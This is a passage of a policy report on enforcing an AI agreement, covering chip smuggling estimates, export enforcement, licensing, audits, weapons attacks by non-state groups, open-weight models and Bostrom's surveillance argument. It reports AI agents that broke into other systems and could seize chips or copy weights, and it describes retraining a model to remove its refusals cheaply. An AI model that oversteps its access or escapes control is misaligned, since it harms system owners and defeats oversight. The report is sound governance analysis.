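
Nobody can count these chips directly. Grunewald and Fist used reports from six news outlets and searched three Chinese online marketplaces, where they found 132 listings for controlled chips. They estimated how many sellers were active and how many chips each sold in a year, made a second estimate from another smuggling pathway, and combined the two. They acknowledge that some of the listings are probably fake, but the largest sales never appear online.

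Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 had the combined computing power of 660,000 H100s, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is the median estimate, and about three quarters of that computing power arrived in 2025. The paper uses H100 equivalents because smugglers had moved on to faster models.

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips from both the export side and the import side. On the export side, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100 equivalents. It then lowered the total to account for accusations that may be false and raised it to account for undetected smuggling.

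If half of those 300,000 reached China and investigators had noticed a quarter of all smuggling, the true total would be 150,000 ÷ 0.25, or 600,000. It would be about 190,000 if they had noticed 80%, and 1.5 million if they had noticed only 10%. Epoch AI's central guess for the detection rate is 25%, partly because investigators seem to detect about that share of tax evasion. Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, and there is hardly any evidence about it from the chip trade.

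On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by their likely sales, as Grunewald and Fist had done. This gave a median of 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the export side. Both calculations draw on some of the same press reports and may count the same chips, so their agreement provides less support than two independent estimates would. Averaging them also narrowed the final range, which makes the result seem more certain than it is.

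Two cases make up about 89% of the alleged total. One is a prosecution of employees of the server maker Supermicro, and the other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. If the missing 50,000 turned out to be in a warehouse, the alleged total would fall from roughly 280,000 H100 equivalents to 170,000.

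### What share of the chips escaped

Epoch AI's median estimate is roughly 3% of the world's AI computing power, which implies a world total of about 22 million H100 equivalents. It also estimates that the alleged cases alone equal about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which implies a lawful supply of about 1.2 million H100 equivalents. The last column of the table assumes that all the smuggled chips could work together at 40% of their top speed.

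| Epoch AI's estimate | Smuggled H100 equivalents | Share of world total | Share of China's total | Time for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low end | 290,000 | 1.3% | 19% | 50 days |
| Median | 660,000 | 3% | 35% | 22 days |
| High end | 1.6 million | 7% | 57% | 9 days |

About 97% of the world's AI chips stayed out of smugglers' hands under the export controls, but smuggling may still have raised China's computing power, which the controls were supposed to limit, by half. An agreement that limited training would have much the same problem, since 3% of the world's AI chips is enough for a frontier training run. The smuggled chips are scattered among many buyers, so nobody could have used them all for one run, but a government that wanted to break an agreement could try to gather them in one place.

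The controls still slowed Chinese developers down, which was a reasonable aim for a trade restriction. Even with the smuggled chips, China had only about 8% of the world's AI computing power. Grunewald and Fist quote the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, who said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

### Few officers and few convictions

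Prosecutors have brought several smuggling cases since the start of 2025. In the largest, the US Justice Department accused Supermicro employees of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to an intermediary that passed them on to China. The indictment explicitly describes only $510 million worth as having arrived. The Texas company Hao Global accepted a plea deal over 1,776 H100s. Prosecutors in Florida and California brought smaller cases, involving about 400 older A100 chips and about 1,600 H100s. Singapore arrested three people in early 2025 on suspicion of misstating where servers worth $390 million would end up. Most of the accusations have not yet been proven in court.

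Grunewald and Fist reported in 2025 that BIS had one export control officer for all of South-East Asia and Australasia, and six across Asia. In May 2024 it reportedly had two in-house Mandarin speakers. BIS spent $55 million on enforcement in 2024, and Grunewald and Fist calculate that smugglers could probably spend more than fifteen times as much on evading the AI chip rules as BIS could on enforcing them. The White House wanted to raise the agency's total budget from $191 million to $313 million for 2026.

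More money would help only if it led to penalties that smugglers paid. Suppose a smuggler would earn $50 million from a $120 million order and would face a fine of $200 million if caught. Grunewald and Fist think penalties of that size were possible in the large cases of 2024. Under the formula given earlier, deterring the smuggler requires a chance of detection above 50 ÷ (50 + 200), or 20%, which is slightly below Epoch AI's guess of 25%. But many smugglers live where American courts can't reach them. If only one in ten of those caught paid, the expected fine would drop to $20 million and the required chance of detection would rise to 71%.

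The server makers and distributors are easier to punish, because they have assets in the United States and want to stay in business. In December 2024, a US Senate committee report recommended that BIS treat a company as knowing about a violation if it ignored obvious warning signs. Under that rule, companies would gain much less by not asking questions.

### Rules on where chips may be

Grunewald and Fist also want BIS to require a notification whenever a controlled chip leaves the United States or changes owner abroad. This would create part of the register that an AI agreement needs. To check the register, they propose that owners abroad regularly prove that their chips aren't in China, using timed messages like those described in the section on detection.

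The Chip Security Act, which members of both American parties introduced in Congress in May 2025, took up this idea. As introduced, the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that controlled chips be equipped with location verification before export. It also required exporters to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues that smuggling is rampant and that BIS lacks the resources to stop it.

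Location checks would make the Malaysian trick much harder, because the chips would have to keep responding from Malaysia after the inspectors had left. But a chip that stops responding may have been smuggled, broken or switched off. If 5% of a million exported chips failed each year, officials would have to account for 50,000 of them. Owners would need to hand in broken chips or let someone inspect them, because otherwise a smuggler could report every missing chip as broken. Location checks would also do nothing about chips already in China, which can keep working without responding.

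Chinese companies can avoid the problem by renting chips in other countries and using them over the internet, which American rules generally allow. Epoch AI leaves these chips out of its estimate. They would pass a location check even if the customer were training a model that an AI agreement prohibited.

### Would a shared control work better?

China doesn't want the American controls to succeed, a weakness that better enforcement in the United States can't fix. Selling smuggled chips isn't illegal in China, and reporters for the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times each found dozens of traders offering them, some on ordinary shopping sites. Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments reportedly limit what BIS may investigate in China, so American officers mostly have to catch the chips before they arrive.

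The rules have also kept changing. In April 2025 the United States restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. It lifted the restriction in July, and China then discouraged its companies from buying the chip. Smuggling probably grew during the ban and may have shrunk afterwards, so part of the rise in 2025 reflects changes in the rules.

If China had agreed to the control, its police could close the shops and its customs officers could inspect the cargo. A trader would risk prison at both ends of the route. Countries in between would have less reason to fear offending one side by helping the other. A shared control should therefore work considerably better against ordinary smugglers working for profit.

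A group of states might also be slower to update its export list, because its members usually have to agree, whereas the United States can change its own list whenever it likes. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which member states coordinate export controls on weapons and sensitive technology, decides by consensus. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that critics accuse Russia of blocking updates to the arrangement's lists. A chip control that couldn't change for two years would miss two generations of chips. An AI agreement should let its technical body update the list unless a majority of members objects.

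A shared control would also have to cover far more chips. American officers only need to stop chips from reaching China. Under a limit on training, inspectors would have to account for the chips in every member country, including millions in the United States. American companies that now obey the export rules could start buying on the black market if the agreement cut off their supply.

The worst case is a member government that smuggles chips itself. Its police would protect the traders while its diplomats reported progress on enforcement. Controls shared by all parties make private smuggling harder, but the other parties would still need inspections and intelligence to detect smuggling by a government.

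### Licences for developers and checks on cloud customers

National law could limit AI developers more directly than it limits traders, because a frontier developer has offices, staff and enormous buildings, which are harder to hide than a mislabelled shipment of chips. The law could require a licence for any training run above a certain size. To get one, the company would have to register its chips, describe the planned run and admit inspectors. A government could also suspend the licence while it investigated, which a company might fear more than a fine it could pay out of one week's revenue.

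Cloud companies need separate rules because their customers decide what the chips do. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report large training runs that might help hackers. Such checks would enforce a high limit on training compute much better than a low one. At $2 an hour for an H100, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take about 350 million chip-hours and cost nearly $700 million, so no provider could overlook the customer. A run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, would cost only about $1.4 million, and many ordinary businesses spend that much on computing.

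The customer could also divide the work among ten providers and pay each $140,000. Banks face the same problem when money launderers split large sums into small deposits. To detect it, the providers would have to report their larger customers to a common authority, which could add up the accounts and look for shared owners. The authority would then hold a list of what thousands of companies were spending on AI, and those companies would want strong guarantees that their competitors wouldn't see it.

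### What the European Commission can now do

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to such a system for developers. Its rules for makers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks that a model meets this threshold. It must also test the model for dangerous behaviour, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

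The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and order the developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. If breaking a rule were worth €15 billion to that company, the fine alone would deter it only if the chance of detection exceeded 91%. Losing the European market could cost it much more, so the power to order a model's withdrawal is probably the stronger threat.

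The Act is a poor substitute for an arms control law, though, because it sets no limit on the computation used in training. A company that trains a model with 10²⁷ operations only takes on more duties. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and it does little about a model trained in Texas and never offered in Europe. Its reporting system would still be useful if other large markets copied the 10²⁵ threshold, because developers would already be counting their operations and reporting them to a regulator by the time governments agreed on a limit.

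### Outside audits and insiders who speak up

Regulators can't check every record themselves, so they often rely on outside auditors. Illinois has written audits of frontier AI developers into state law. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, the lawyers Martin and Kelly (2026) argue more broadly that governments can constrain the development and release of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

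An auditor could compare a developer's electricity bills, chip purchases and training logs, and ask about anything that didn't match. This is ordinary accounting work and much less intrusive than an inspection by a rival government. But a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace a strict one with a lenient one. In 2001 the American energy company Enron collapsed after its auditor had approved misleading accounts for years while earning large fees from it. For an AI agreement, the regulator should assign and rotate the auditors, and companies should pay for them through a common fund.

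A single American state can't carry out a treaty. Its law may reach companies that do business there, but it can't compel the Pentagon to open a data centre to inspectors or stop a chip shipment at a port in California. Federal law would have to do both. State laws could give auditors some experience with frontier developers before a national system needed them.

Employees will often know about a violation before any auditor does. They take a large personal risk by reporting it, particularly if most of their wealth is in company shares that would lose value. EU law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act from dismissal and other retaliation, but this protection doesn't make up for the fall in the value of their shares.

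American financial law goes further and pays for information. The Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects in large cases. Grunewald and Fist estimate that this programme has helped bring in between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties since 2011. They propose the same for chip smuggling, as did a bipartisan Senate bill of April 2025, and they would also let private citizens sue violators and keep part of the penalty. If an informant received 10% of the €1.5 billion fine in the example above, the reward would be €150 million, more than nearly all employees hold in shares. Large rewards also attract false reports, so officials would need staff to sort through them, and BIS had few to spare.

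### Violations that nobody intended

All these rules work best against people who know they are breaking them. But a company might break them by accident, for example if it miscounts the operations in a run or a customer uses its chips for something forbidden. Its AI agents might also break the rules on their own. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and an Australian health portal weren't training models, but an agent that can break into other people's computers could also use their chips, or copy model weights to a place where no licence allows them.

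Even very reliable AI agents would occasionally break the rules in serious ways if companies ran enough of them. Suppose a company's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day and one task in a million ends in a serious breach. That company would have a breach about every ten days, and twenty such companies would together have about two a day.

A law that punished only deliberate violations would give developers a reason not to watch their agents closely, just as American export law gives chip sellers a reason not to ask where their chips go. But punishing every accident as harshly as a deliberate violation would lead companies to hide their accidents. If an outsider has a 10% chance of discovering a hidden violation and the fine for hiding it is $100 million, hiding it costs the company $10 million on average. The company will therefore report the violation only if the fine for a reported violation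 is less than $10 million.

The fine for an accident that a company reports promptly should therefore be small, though the company should also pay to repair the damage and give investigators the agent's logs. The fine for concealing an accident should be far larger. The government could take away the licence of a company that kept having the same accident, even if it reported every one, because an agent that repeatedly breaks out is dangerous whatever its developer intended.

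Other governments would still want to know whether a company's accident counted as a violation by its home state. Under general international law, a state isn't automatically responsible for what private companies do, but a treaty can require it to prevent and punish certain acts. An AI agreement could give the home state a short deadline, such as 24 hours, to report the accident and stop the agents involved. China could then treat an American company's accident as a violation by the United States only if the US government missed the deadline. Otherwise, China would treat it as the company's offence, for American courts to deal with.

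## Armed groups, criminals and users of open models

Fines and suspended licences do little against cults, militias and drug cartels, which often operate outside the law. A few such groups have attacked people with poison or germs.

### Attacks with poison and germs

In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who had built a commune in Oregon, contaminated restaurant salad bars in a nearby town with salmonella. They hoped to keep other voters at home during a county election. The attack made 751 people ill and put 45 in hospital, but nobody died. Health officials first blamed careless restaurant staff. The truth came out a year later, when the guru fell out with his closest aides and publicly accused them.

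Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday sect, wanted to kill far more people. It set up a weapons laboratory in 1990 and started with biological weapons. Members sprayed botulinum toxin near American bases, the Imperial Palace and the parliament, but the toxin was harmless and nobody noticed, according to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror*. In 1993 they released anthrax over a neighbourhood. Some pets and birds died, but no people were hurt.

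The sect had more success with the nerve agent sarin, which it used to kill eight people in Matsumoto in 1994. On 20 March 1995 members released sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500, according to *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016).

Rosenau (2001) argues in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* that Aum's biological failures suggest such weapons are harder to make than many people claimed, since the group had plenty of money, dedicated staff and strong motivation. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a study based on interviews with members, some of them on death row (NTI, *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*). He concluded that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but biology takes "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism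 Threat*, 2011).

The police could have stopped the Tokyo attack. Months earlier they had found traces of sarin near Aum's compound, but they moved slowly, partly because Aum was a legally recognised religion. When its leaders learned that a raid was coming, they attacked in a hurry, and the sarin they used was impure, which probably saved many lives.

Islamic State governed territory, an advantage that Aum lacked. At first it used crude devices, but from July 2015 it fired mustard agent in mortar rounds and rockets, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *The Evolution of the Islamic State's Chemical Weapons Efforts*. It carried out eight recorded attacks in April 2016 alone. The OPCW (2024) found reasonable grounds to believe that the group had used mustard agent in the Syrian town of Marea in September 2015. This was the first time the OPCW's investigators had blamed a non-state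 actor for a chemical attack in Syria, according to the Arms Control Association's *Islamic State Group Blamed for Chemical Attack in Syria*.

ISIL's chemical attack on the Iraqi town of Taza Khurmatu in 2016 killed two children and injured thousands of people, according to UN News' *UN investigative team outlines findings around ISIL chemical weapons use*. UNITAD, the UN team that investigated ISIL's crimes in Iraq, thinks the group may have used chemical weapons there at least 12 more times. The authorities may also have stopped four attempts in Baghdad in the summer of 2016.

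The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that these attacks caused comparatively little death and destruction. The last recorded attack in Syria was in January 2017, when the group was already losing Mosul, its largest city.

### Why the bans on states helped only partly

The chemical weapons ban probably kept some toxic chemicals out of Islamic State's hands. Ships carried the last of Syria's declared chemicals, including mustard agent, out of the country in June 2014, the same month the group declared its caliphate. If the chemicals had stayed, the group might have captured tonnes of them, but instead it had to make its own mustard agent.

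The ban did much less to change what these groups wanted. Aum's leaders knew that murder carried the death penalty in Japan, which executed 13 members in 2018. UN News reports that Islamic State paid its fighters bonuses for using chemical weapons and made "martyrdom payments" if they died. A penalty can't deter someone who is willing to die, so police have to find the plot before the attack. The Rajneeshees were easier to deter in principle, because they disguised their attack as food poisoning, which suggests that they feared punishment.

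An AI agreement would face similar groups, but what they could do would depend on whether they wanted to train a model, use an existing one or build a weapon.

### Training or stealing a leading model

Almost no group could train a frontier model, which would cost nearly $700 million in chip rental. Researchers at King's College London estimated that Islamic State took in as much as $1.9 billion in 2014, so it might have had enough money. But it would also have needed the chips, expert engineers, and a building safe from bombing for five months. Controls on chip sales and checks on cloud customers should be enough to prevent such groups from training a frontier model.

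Many criminal groups could pay for a training run of 10²⁴ operations, but they would have little reason to, since they can download a better model for free.

A group that wanted a frontier model would do better to steal one. In 2024 RAND researchers listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including hacking, bribing employees and breaking into buildings. They proposed five levels of security, and only the highest is meant to withstand the most capable governments. Developers should be able to keep out ordinary criminals well before they can keep out a major intelligence service. But a government that stole a model might pass it on or lose control of its copy.

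Because model weights are so large, developers can slow their theft by limiting how fast data leaves their servers. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per weight. At a limit of one megabyte a second, a thief would need 23 days to copy it, which would give guards time to notice. A thief who first compressed the weights to half a byte each would need about six days. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it had begun limiting outgoing data in this way. The method doesn't stop an employee from walking out with a disk, so developers also need to restrict who can reach the machines.

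National law could require these measures, along with regular tests by hired hackers and a report to the government within hours of a suspected theft. The police could then look for the thieves before copies spread. A stolen model is still hard to sell openly, and most buyers would have to rent the chips to run it.

### How far behind the open models are

Nobody needs to steal an open-weight model, and the best of them are only a few months behind the leading closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open models took to match closed models' earlier scores. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, compared the length of the tasks that models can complete, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The other two estimates in the table cover only hacking skills. One is from the UK AI Security Institute,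 reported in NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, and the other is from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Scores of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Scores of Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
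| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Hacking skills | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking skills of GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Mozilla promotes open models, and its chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy, but the other estimates are similar. The gap has also narrowed from the six to ten months that the UK institute estimated for most of 2025.

Withholding a dangerous model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, may keep its abilities from criminals for only about half a year unless someone also restricts open models.

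The gap is wider for people with little hardware. The weights of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and one common program for running it requires at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips. On the index Mozilla uses, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below it.

But a gang can rent chips instead of buying them. Kimi K3 would fit on about 24 H100s, which would cost roughly $35,000 a month to rent at $2 an hour each. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would make this harder, because its memory limit for unmonitored clusters is too low for Kimi K3 in its published form. Smaller models would still fit within the limit, and so would a compressed version of Kimi K3.

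Adapting a model costs even less. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. In 2023 researchers did this to the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

### Rules on release and monitoring by providers

Nobody can recall published weights, so a rule has to take effect before release. A government could require developers to test each model first, along with a copy whose refusals have been removed, since criminals would use that version. If the tests showed a serious danger, the developer would have to keep the weights private or delay release until others had prepared for the danger.

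Developers could also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and the UK AI Security Institute filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of a small model's training data. The model still lacked this knowledge after they trained it further on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such material. But it could use the information when someone included it in a question, so filtering gives little protection if the user can find the documents elsewhere.

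A rule restricting open releases would need China's support. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, had open weights in August 2026, and that seven of those eight were Chinese. If the United States alone restricted releases, users everywhere could download Chinese models instead. The protocol Bessent described, which is meant to keep powerful models from non-state actors, would therefore have to cover open releases by Chinese companies.

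A permanent ban would also sacrifice the benefits of open models. They let a hospital keep its patients' data on its own computers and let researchers study how a model works, and they cost much less than closed models. Delaying the release of the few models that fail a test would preserve most of these benefits.

Companies that keep their weights private can monitor how customers use a model and ban those who misuse it. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. Anthropic banned the accounts only after the thefts. A provider could catch more criminals by checking customers' identities and sharing warnings with other providers, though a careful criminal can split the work into questions that each look harmless.

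Nobody monitors a model that runs on a gang's own computers. Strict monitoring of closed models may push criminals towards open ones, although these would be some months older.

### Armed drones built from civilian parts

Armed groups already carry out many drone attacks. More than 65 such groups have drones, according to a count by the Danish Institute for International Studies that Swissinfo reports. More than 90% of such attacks take place in the Middle East and North Africa, according to *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025). *Drone Terror Rising* (Solano, 2026) reports that armed drones played a key part in four simultaneous attacks on Nigerian forces by a branch of Islamic State in October 2025.

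Criminals in Latin America fit explosives to drones that cost $600–1,200. Mondaq's *How Latin America's Security Landscape Is Being Transformed By Drones* counts 670 incidents with weaponised drones there in eight years, more than 72% of them since January 2025. The rate rose from two or three a month before that date to about 24 since, though better reporting may explain part of the rise. Some groups have sent members to Ukraine to learn from the war.

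These figures don't show that armed groups have autonomous weapons. BISI's *The Weaponisation of Commercial Drones by Insurgent Groups* describes drones as remotely piloted and generally with little ability to make decisions. Some can fly to coordinates on their own, but a person has chosen the target. The best-known claim of autonomous use comes from a UN panel, which reported in 2021 that Turkish-made drones in Libya could attack without a link to an operator. The panel gave no proof that any had done so, and the drones belonged to forces fighting for the UN-recognised government.

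The computer scientist Stuart Russell expects this to change. In *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* (2022), he argues that anyone can combine free AI software with a small processor to turn a photography drone into an autonomous weapon, and that once someone has adapted the software, it will inevitably spread around the world. The parts he describes are on sale, but building a drone that reliably finds the right target is harder. A group that doesn't mind killing bystanders, though, can accept many mistakes that an army wouldn't.

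#### What Myanmar shows about controlling parts

Myanmar's drone war has become the most active after Ukraine's. After the 2021 coup, resistance groups turned commercial drones into bombers, and ACLED's *The War From the Sky* describes drones as their entire "air force". Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo (2026), in *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups*, attribute the rapid spread of drones to commercial parts, freely available instructions, networks for sharing knowledge, and improvised workshops.

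By July 2025, jammers and supply problems were crippling the groups' drone fleets, according to Deutsche Welle's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* (2025). Controls on parts can therefore hurt a group that needs hundreds of drones a month, but they would do little against one that needs five, because five people can each buy one.

Jamming gives these groups, like armies, a reason to want autonomous drones. So far, fibre-optic cable is a simpler solution. Horsey and colleagues report that drones in Myanmar now trail these cables, which keep a human pilot in control through a link that jammers can't block. The cable limits how far the drone can fly, so autonomy would still be tempting for attacks on more distant targets.

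Governments have a better chance of controlling explosives and detonators than processors. But resistance groups in Myanmar also make their own bombs. Drone makers could program their products to stay away from airports and government buildings, as the Chinese company DJI long did. But DJI dropped this restriction in the United States in January 2025 and now only warns the pilot.

A treaty between states could have the most effect on armed groups' larger weapons. Around nine armed groups in Africa have military-grade drones, according to allAfrica's *Drones*, and the Houthis in Yemen owe much of their arsenal to Iran. A ban on giving autonomous weapons to armed groups would reduce this supply if the supplying governments complied. Resolution 1540 isn't a substitute, because it doesn't cover drones with ordinary explosives.

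### Limiting the damage when prevention fails

Some attacks will get past every control, so governments also need ways to limit the damage. If the police stop 80% of attempts and defences reduce the harm from the rest by 80%, total harm falls to 4% (0.2 × 0.2) of what it would have been. Without defences, the police would have to stop 96% of attempts to achieve the same result.

*Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars* (Allen, 2026) calls for layered defences against drones. Jammers can stop ordinary drones, but an army facing cable-guided or autonomous ones also needs nets, guns and interceptor drones. Myanmar's army has used countermeasures to reduce the rebels' advantage, but has not eliminated it. A city can't put nets over every street, so civilians will remain easier to hit than soldiers.

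If a developer lets software companies search for flaws in their software with its unreleased model, the companies have about half a year to fix what they find before criminal hackers can search with an open model of similar skill. Many hospitals and small firms install fixes late, however, so they would need help.

Defences against disease include early detection of outbreaks, stocks of protective equipment, and faster production of vaccines. Governments can also restrict the physical steps an attacker would need. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that the machines for making it would not be sold to everyone. Such controls matter more if AI models can make up for the lack of skill that held Aum back. An attacker who learns a procedure from a model still needs the materials, and it is uncertain how far advice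 can replace practice.

Defences work less well against a disease that spreads from person to person, because a single release could harm people everywhere.

### Would stopping every small group require universal surveillance?

In a 2019 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom explored what would follow if some invention made mass destruction easy. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

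His main example is a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. A real bomb needs material that is very hard to produce, but physicists in the early 1930s couldn't have known that. He hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, some set of inventions will eventually make devastation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and at getting states to cooperate. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or the loss of half the world's economic output for more than a decade.

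Bostrom considers weaker remedies for such a black ball and finds each of them inadequate:

- Secrecy fails because other scientists would rediscover the idea.
- Controls on materials fail if the ingredients are everywhere.
- Punishment fails because some people would destroy a city even at the cost of their own lives. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group.

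He thinks that halving the number of such people might reduce the risk by only 5–10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to cause devastation. Suppose the number needed is somewhere between one and 10,000, and is equally likely to fall in each of the four tenfold ranges. Halving the number of attackers covers only about 0.3 of one range, so the chance of devastation falls by 0.3/4, or 7.5 percentage points.

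The remaining option is to stop every attacker in advance. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings as they arrive and reports anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that monitoring everyone at $140 per person a year would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output. Every country would have to take part, because attackers could work from any country that refused.

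#### Objections and replies

The forum essay *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want a global catastrophe. The historical record supports this, since very few groups have tried to kill on a large scale with chemical or biological weapons. But that record comes from a time when such weapons were hard to make, and Bostrom notes that both Aum and al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them.

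He accepts that the surveillance itself could do enormous harm. A dictator could use it to crush any rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to punish unpopular beliefs. People who knew they were being recorded might stop saying anything unusual. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never lose power.

False alarms would also be a problem. Suppose eight billion people wore the tags and one in a million was planning mass murder. If the software caught all 8,000 plotters but wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else each year, the police would have eight million innocent suspects, or a thousand for every plotter. Officers could clear most of them by watching the recording. But Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few cities, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

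His replies are narrower than his critics sometimes suggest. He claims only that nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false, and he doesn't judge whether the benefits of surveillance outweigh its dangers. A commenter on another forum essay, *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, says that he calls mass surveillance necessary only against a biological weapon with which one person could kill billions. This slightly understates his position, because his summary says that a general ability to handle easy mass destruction would require it. He says that his argument supports only the power to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns. But a government probably couldn't build a system limited to that power, since the same cameras would record political meetings.

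He also argues against waiting until the danger is clear, because a surveillance system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery could spread within days. One compromise would be to build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused. He admits that even this would make oppression more likely, and quotes a warning that the system would be hard to dismantle if the wrong people took control of it.

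The argument for watching everyone is strongest for a weapon that one person could make from common materials to kill millions. Today's drones don't fit this, because each kills few people and a large attack needs many drones and helpers. An open-weight model might fit it one day if it could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus, but the novice would still need laboratory supplies. As long as an attack depends on something scarce, governments can watch only the people who buy it.

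Universal surveillance could also make it harder to catch governments that cheat, and governments have a worse record with chemical and biological weapons than any private group. A state that watched all its citizens could easily identify an engineer who was about to tell foreign inspectors about a secret data centre. Bostrom recognises that stronger control at home might make conflict between states worse, so he pairs surveillance with a global authority strong enough to restrain governments. As he observes, states are building the means of surveillance much faster than they are building that authority.
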